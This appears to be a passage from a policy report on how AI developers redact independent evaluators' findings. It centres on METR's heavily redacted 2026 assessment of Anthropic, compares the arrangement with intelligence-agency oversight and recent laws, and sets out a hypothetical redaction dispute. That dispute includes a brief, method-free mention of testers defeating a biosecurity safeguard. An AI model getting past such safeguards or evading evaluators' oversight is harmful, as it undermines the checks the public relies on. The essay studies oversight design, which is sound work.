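METR does not seem to have published its findings by early November. This does not suggest that Anthropic was blocking them, because an eight-week inquiry agreed in September would only just be ending. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that it was separate from the investigation of the incidents.

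### A report without most of its evidence

The November report covered how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the improvement came from using AI to do the research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic let METR see data on training and computing power, look at results from unreleased models, and interview staff.

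METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. In the redaction summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without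 revealing the information they protected.

Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves. A different team could reasonably have reached a different answer, so outsiders lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would have if the evidence had been clear.

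METR also said it had seen no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. Readers therefore had very little to examine on whether the acceleration would continue, the point about which METR was least sure.

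Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the information was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

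The safety argument is serious. If a research method doubles the speed of progress, publishing it could lead several companies to adopt it within months. But the same method is worth a great deal to Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. As with an intelligence agency's redactions, outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular cut.

Anthropic did not suppress the main finding, even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. METR's staff could also publicly draw conclusions that were uncomfortable for Anthropic. Cotra wrote that, from her reading, the company seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said the project had begun well before the arrangement for evaluators inside the company and was separate from it. The November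 redactions are therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic will use the narrower powers it announced in October.

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the work, recounts that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

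The public sentence made an uncertain estimate sound firmer and more reassuring, though it was not false. It left no obvious gap that would have led anyone to ask what was missing. Readers found out only because an outsider had seen both versions and could describe the difference.

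## Whether developer review would create the same dependence

An AI developer that removes text from an evaluator's draft acts much like an intelligence agency's reviewers, but its control comes from a contract instead of the President's classification order. The developer is therefore easier to overrule in some ways, but has more power over the evaluator in others.

### How agencies and developers compare

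| Question | Intelligence agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the information secret? | The President's classification order | A contract with the evaluator, backed by trade secret law |
| What can happen to someone who reveals it? | Dismissal, loss of clearance or prison | A lawsuit and loss of access, or prison in some cases of theft |
| Who lets the overseer in? | Congress, by law, for the Board and inspectors general | The developer |
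| Who can end the access? | The President can dismiss the people, but their offices remain | The developer, within the terms of the contract |
| Who sets the scope? | Usually the overseer | The developer, after negotiation |
| Who can publish over an objection? | The President, or the House or Senate for its own committee | The evaluator, if the contract allows it |

A developer cannot classify information, and its confidentiality agreement binds only the evaluator that signed it, so a journalist who works out the same fact independently may print it. Since 2016, trade secret law has also protected individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator's employee who found evidence of a crime could therefore take it to a prosecutor without breaking trade secret law.

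Public bodies can also force a developer to hand over documents. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the AI industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. After METR published its November report on Anthropic without most of its key evidence, some people demanded that Congress at least see the full version, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. A committee could try to obtain it by subpoena, and Anthropic could not object that the text was classified. If a senator then read a passage aloud at a hearing, the Speech or Debate Clause would protect the senator from a lawsuit.

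Evaluators can also do some of their work without a developer's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in which no company took part. An inspector general has no comparable way to study a secret surveillance programme from outside. But outsiders can test only released models, and METR's most important recent findings concerned unreleased models and what AI agents did inside the companies.

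An outside evaluator of AI systems is in a weaker position than an inspector general. The CIA's inspector general keeps the legal right to question employees and read records even after a harsh report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that access for organisations like METR depends on company policy. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", The Indian Express reported. A company can let an evaluator's contract lapse and hire someone else, whereas a President who dismisses an inspector general leaves a vacancy that Congress can see.

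So the dependence is of a different kind. Horowitz could usually get the records eventually, but he had to wait for other agencies before he could publish what he found in them. METR can now publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, subject to redactions, but it needs Anthropic's consent for any access.

Mother Jones contrasts the evaluators with bank examiners, whom it describes as much more strictly independent. American bank examiners work for public agencies with a legal right to inspect a bank's books, so a bank cannot get rid of them by ending a contract. But their reports are normally confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish them. An evaluator with the same protection would have secure access but might still be unable to tell the public what it found.

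### Hazards, trade secrets and embarrassment

Companies openly give two reasons for withholding information from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both: some information "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". A company might also withhold information because it is embarrassing, though no company would give that reason.

The best reason to review a draft is the danger of misuse. A report might include the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, or describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed. The people such a passage could harm have no say in whether it is published. The developer should have the chance to warn the evaluator, but a biosecurity specialist or a government laboratory could decide whether the danger is real, and would have less reason than the developer to exaggerate it.

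Trade secrets also deserve protection. A company that has spent years and a great deal of money on a training method will not show it to outsiders who might pass it on to a rival. The evaluator METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level its researchers use codenames for unreleased models. These precautions prevent accidental leaks, but they don't determine what a published report may contain.

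American courts routinely decide whether a company can keep a document secret. The company explains why disclosure would hurt it, and the judge can read the document privately, hear the other side, and seal only part of it. An evaluator and a developer could appoint someone to do the same.

Embarrassment is never a good reason to remove text, but it is easy to confuse with commercial sensitivity. Suppose a report shows that one company's safeguards fail twice as often as a competitor's. The company would lose customers if this were published, so the finding is commercially sensitive in a loose sense. A better test is how people would use the information. If a rival could use it to build a better model, it may be a trade secret. If customers would use it to decide which company to trust, the company is asking the evaluator to withhold what the evaluation was meant to find out.

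Sometimes the test gives no clear answer. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that an evaluator may need information to judge a model's risk that the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. The evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's November report, for example, bore on the risk and might also have helped competitors.

Secrecy can also undermine safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues for sharing as much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions as possible. She explains that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed information privately, so they learn how to train and monitor models safely mainly from what the others publish. Publication also brings in scientists who would not profit from faster development. It lets readers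 judge the evaluators too, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR did not release its prompts or code for the Hugging Face investigation. Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards, where a competitor that copies the method makes its own models safer. It is weaker for research methods that make models more capable, which Anthropic said it was protecting in November. The developer does not need to make the final decision in either case. Somebody still has to decide which passages concern safeguards and which reveal research methods, and the developer has an interest in calling a safeguard's failure a research secret.

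### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove text from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed information for five years.

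SB 53 does not list embarrassment among the permitted reasons for redaction. A developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, so an evaluator's finding that it missed a commitment may be evidence for the state's Attorney General. But the redaction rules apply to documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. SB 53 does not require the developer to admit an outside auditor or specify what the developer may cut from an auditor's report. It also does not assign anyone to check the cuts before publication.

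New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave the state's Attorney General and its homeland security division the right to see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought much of the Act closer to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the Act mainly covers the developer's own documents, so it would give little help to an evaluator in a dispute over a paragraph.

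Two other California bills deal more directly with auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. This would give auditors more power, because a developer that refused access could lose its certificate. But certification would be voluntary, and developers might look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them. That might discourage misconduct, but it would not help an auditor whose client cuts parts of the report.

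The European Union goes further on access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. In some circumstances it can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials who receive trade secrets must keep them confidential.

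Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of these models, with cuts only where national security law requires them. They include the outside evaluators' reports as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

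European officials can therefore see much more than the public can, and could notice if a company's public summary was misleading. But the Code leaves the relationship between company and evaluator to their contract, so a company whose contract lets it veto a report could keep that report from both the public and the AI Office.

Congress could also replace the state laws. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden much of them, and Mowshowitz doubts that passing it would be better than passing nothing. A national law could give evaluators firmer rights, but it could also replace the disclosure duties in California and New York with weaker ones or none.

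### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

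The board committee must "oversee and receive reports" from the outside auditors and see that the company fixes any problems, according to the text of the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This could help, because directors who had read a damaging report could not later claim that nobody had told them. But the accord does not require the company to publish the report or send a copy to a regulator, and it does not limit what the company may cut. Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to their agency's head, but the accord does not require the auditors to report to Congress.

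The accord also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. Trump called this approach self-policing, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company could keep every promise in the accord and still control everything the public learns from its auditor.

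Anthropic's October terms for METR are much better than this minimum. The day before Anthropic announced them, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, NDTV reported. Private interviews matter because employees may be less candid with a manager in the room, and freedom to publish can't make up for information they withhold.

The new terms do not cover all of METR's work with Anthropic. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under an earlier agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but made no cuts, and that they expected different terms in future.

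OpenAI's commitments are less specific. In September it said that companies and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that evaluators should control their findings while companies protect sensitive information. That leaves open who decides whether a particular finding is sensitive. This matters because a contract that Reuters saw has language that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company with that right could keep confidential facts out of a report without having to veto the report itself.

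Money can also affect an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The evaluators' open letter opposed significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic's fees may matter little to a company as large as Accenture, but the people who run the joint business could still have a lot to lose from a hostile report.

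### A dispute under stricter terms

The following hypothetical case and contract show how better terms might work. A developer has promised in its published framework to finish an outside security test of each new model before its staff start using the model for research. A standing panel of evaluators finds that staff started using one model 19 days before the test ended.

The developer does not dispute the dates but objects to two paragraphs of the draft. Paragraph 14 explains how testers got past the model's safeguard against biological misuse. Paragraph 22 quotes an email in which a manager admitted that the test was unfinished, and gives the number of chips the model was running on.

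On day 0, the panel sends the draft to the developer and an unredacted copy to a regulator. The contract gives the developer 15 days to object, and silence counts as consent. The developer can object only to hazardous technical detail, trade secrets, customer data and legally privileged material, and it must identify the words and the ground for each objection.

On day 11, the developer objects to paragraph 14. The panel agrees that the paragraph would help someone defeat the safeguard, and the two sides settle on a substitute: "Testers got past the safeguard in one afternoon, without specialist knowledge." The published report will put this sentence in brackets, as the Canadian committee does with its summaries, so readers know it was negotiated.

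The panel and the developer cannot agree on paragraph 22. The developer claims that all of it is a trade secret and offers the sentence "some testing continued after internal use began" instead. That sentence is true, but it leaves out that a manager knew. The panel agrees to remove the number of chips, which a competitor might use to estimate the model's cost, but insists on keeping the email.

The dispute goes to a retired judge with a technical adviser. The two sides chose both before the panel's first inquiry, when neither side knew which decisions would favour it. The judge has ten days to decide. She agrees to remove the number of chips but finds nothing in the email that a competitor could use. The panel publishes on day 25, with a visible gap where the number had been.

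If the judge had ruled for the developer on the email, the panel could still have written that it disagreed with the removal of evidence about what managers knew. Readers would not have seen the email, but they would have known to ask about that evidence.

| Term | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Listed grounds | The developer removing anything that is not already public | It can describe embarrassing facts as trade secrets |
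| 15 days, after which silence means consent | Delay by a slow or reluctant reviewer | It can object to everything on day 15, or overlook a real danger |
| Marked gaps | Readers mistaking a shortened report for a complete one | They cannot tell how important the missing words are |
| Agreed substitute text | A whole finding disappearing because one detail is dangerous | The substitute may be too mild |
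| Right to publish disagreement | The evaluator appearing to approve a cut | Readers cannot check who is right |
| Outside decider | The developer judging its own objections | The decider may defer to the developer's expertise |
| Unredacted copy for the regulator | The evidence remaining only with the developer and evaluator | The regulator may do nothing |

The deadline changes the bargaining most because, as in the earlier example, the panel can refuse a bad cut and still publish on time. But the rule that silence means consent would be reckless if applied mechanically to paragraph 14. A tired employee might miss the passage, and the contract would then permit the panel to publish instructions for misuse. A better rule would let the panel or the regulator withhold hazardous detail even after the deadline, provided the report marked the omission.

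The contract could discourage blanket objections by making the developer pay the decider's costs when most of its objections fail. It should also require a public notice if either side ends the work early. Otherwise the developer could avoid all seven terms by leaving before the panel finished its draft, as the four companies in METR's assessment could have done.

Even then, the terms would apply only to what the panel had found. If the developer had set the dates of the inquiry to exclude the 19 days, the panel would not have written paragraph 22. The panel might also leave the email out of its first draft because its contract was due for renewal. A fixed term long enough for several reports would help with that, but the developer would still eventually decide whether to renew.

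A real finding somewhat like the panel's has already come out under much weaker terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the review, and METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

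Anthropic also let METR (2026) assess the cuts to its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, as it had with the 2025 pilot report. So a cooperative developer may already allow much of what the model contract would guarantee. The contract would matter most when a developer stopped being cooperative, for instance just before a share sale or after a serious accident.

### Whether developers would refuse

One objection to strict terms is that developers would turn evaluators away. A company that dislikes the model contract could refuse it and hire a more accommodating firm or rely on its own staff. It could also let the evaluator in but share less information. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data for the November report knowing that it could redact any of that data. If an outside judge had been able to order publication, Anthropic might have withheld some of it, and METR's conclusions would have rested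 on weaker evidence.

This is a real drawback, because a well-informed evaluator who can publish only conclusions may be more useful than a poorly informed one who can publish everything, at least if readers trust the evaluator. The model contract reduces the problem by protecting genuine trade secrets, but it cannot remove it, because a company may not trust the judge to recognise a trade secret.

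However, developers sometimes accept terms they first resisted, as Anthropic reportedly did in October. Its public reasons to agree included its chief executive's own call for editorial freedom and the evaluators' open letter, but nobody outside the talks knows whether these were decisive. It is also hard to infer from one company's concession to the best-known evaluator what a less prominent one could obtain, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval.

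If the law required developers to admit auditors, a developer could no longer threaten to keep everyone out, so evaluators would not have to soften their wording or accept extensive cuts to get access. The law could also set minimum terms for every developer, so that no company would lose an advantage by accepting them first. According to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape in state laws and in Congress, where Senator Blumenthal has proposed making such audits compulsory.

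A duty to admit an auditor is not enough if the developer can choose the auditor. It could pick the firm with the gentlest reports and pay it generously for other work. A law would also need to cover the auditor's appointment, fees and dismissal, perhaps by having a regulator assign auditors from a list and collect the money from developers. It would also have to say what records the auditor may see, or developers could comply by allowing only a narrow inquiry.

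The law would have to cover publication too. If it gave auditors full access but sent their reports only to the regulator, the result would resemble bank examination. Officials might also try to classify parts of a report on AI and cyberattacks once the regulator had a copy, because the classification order applies to information that the government controls. The developer and evaluator could then have to wait for an agency to clear the report, even if they agreed on every word.
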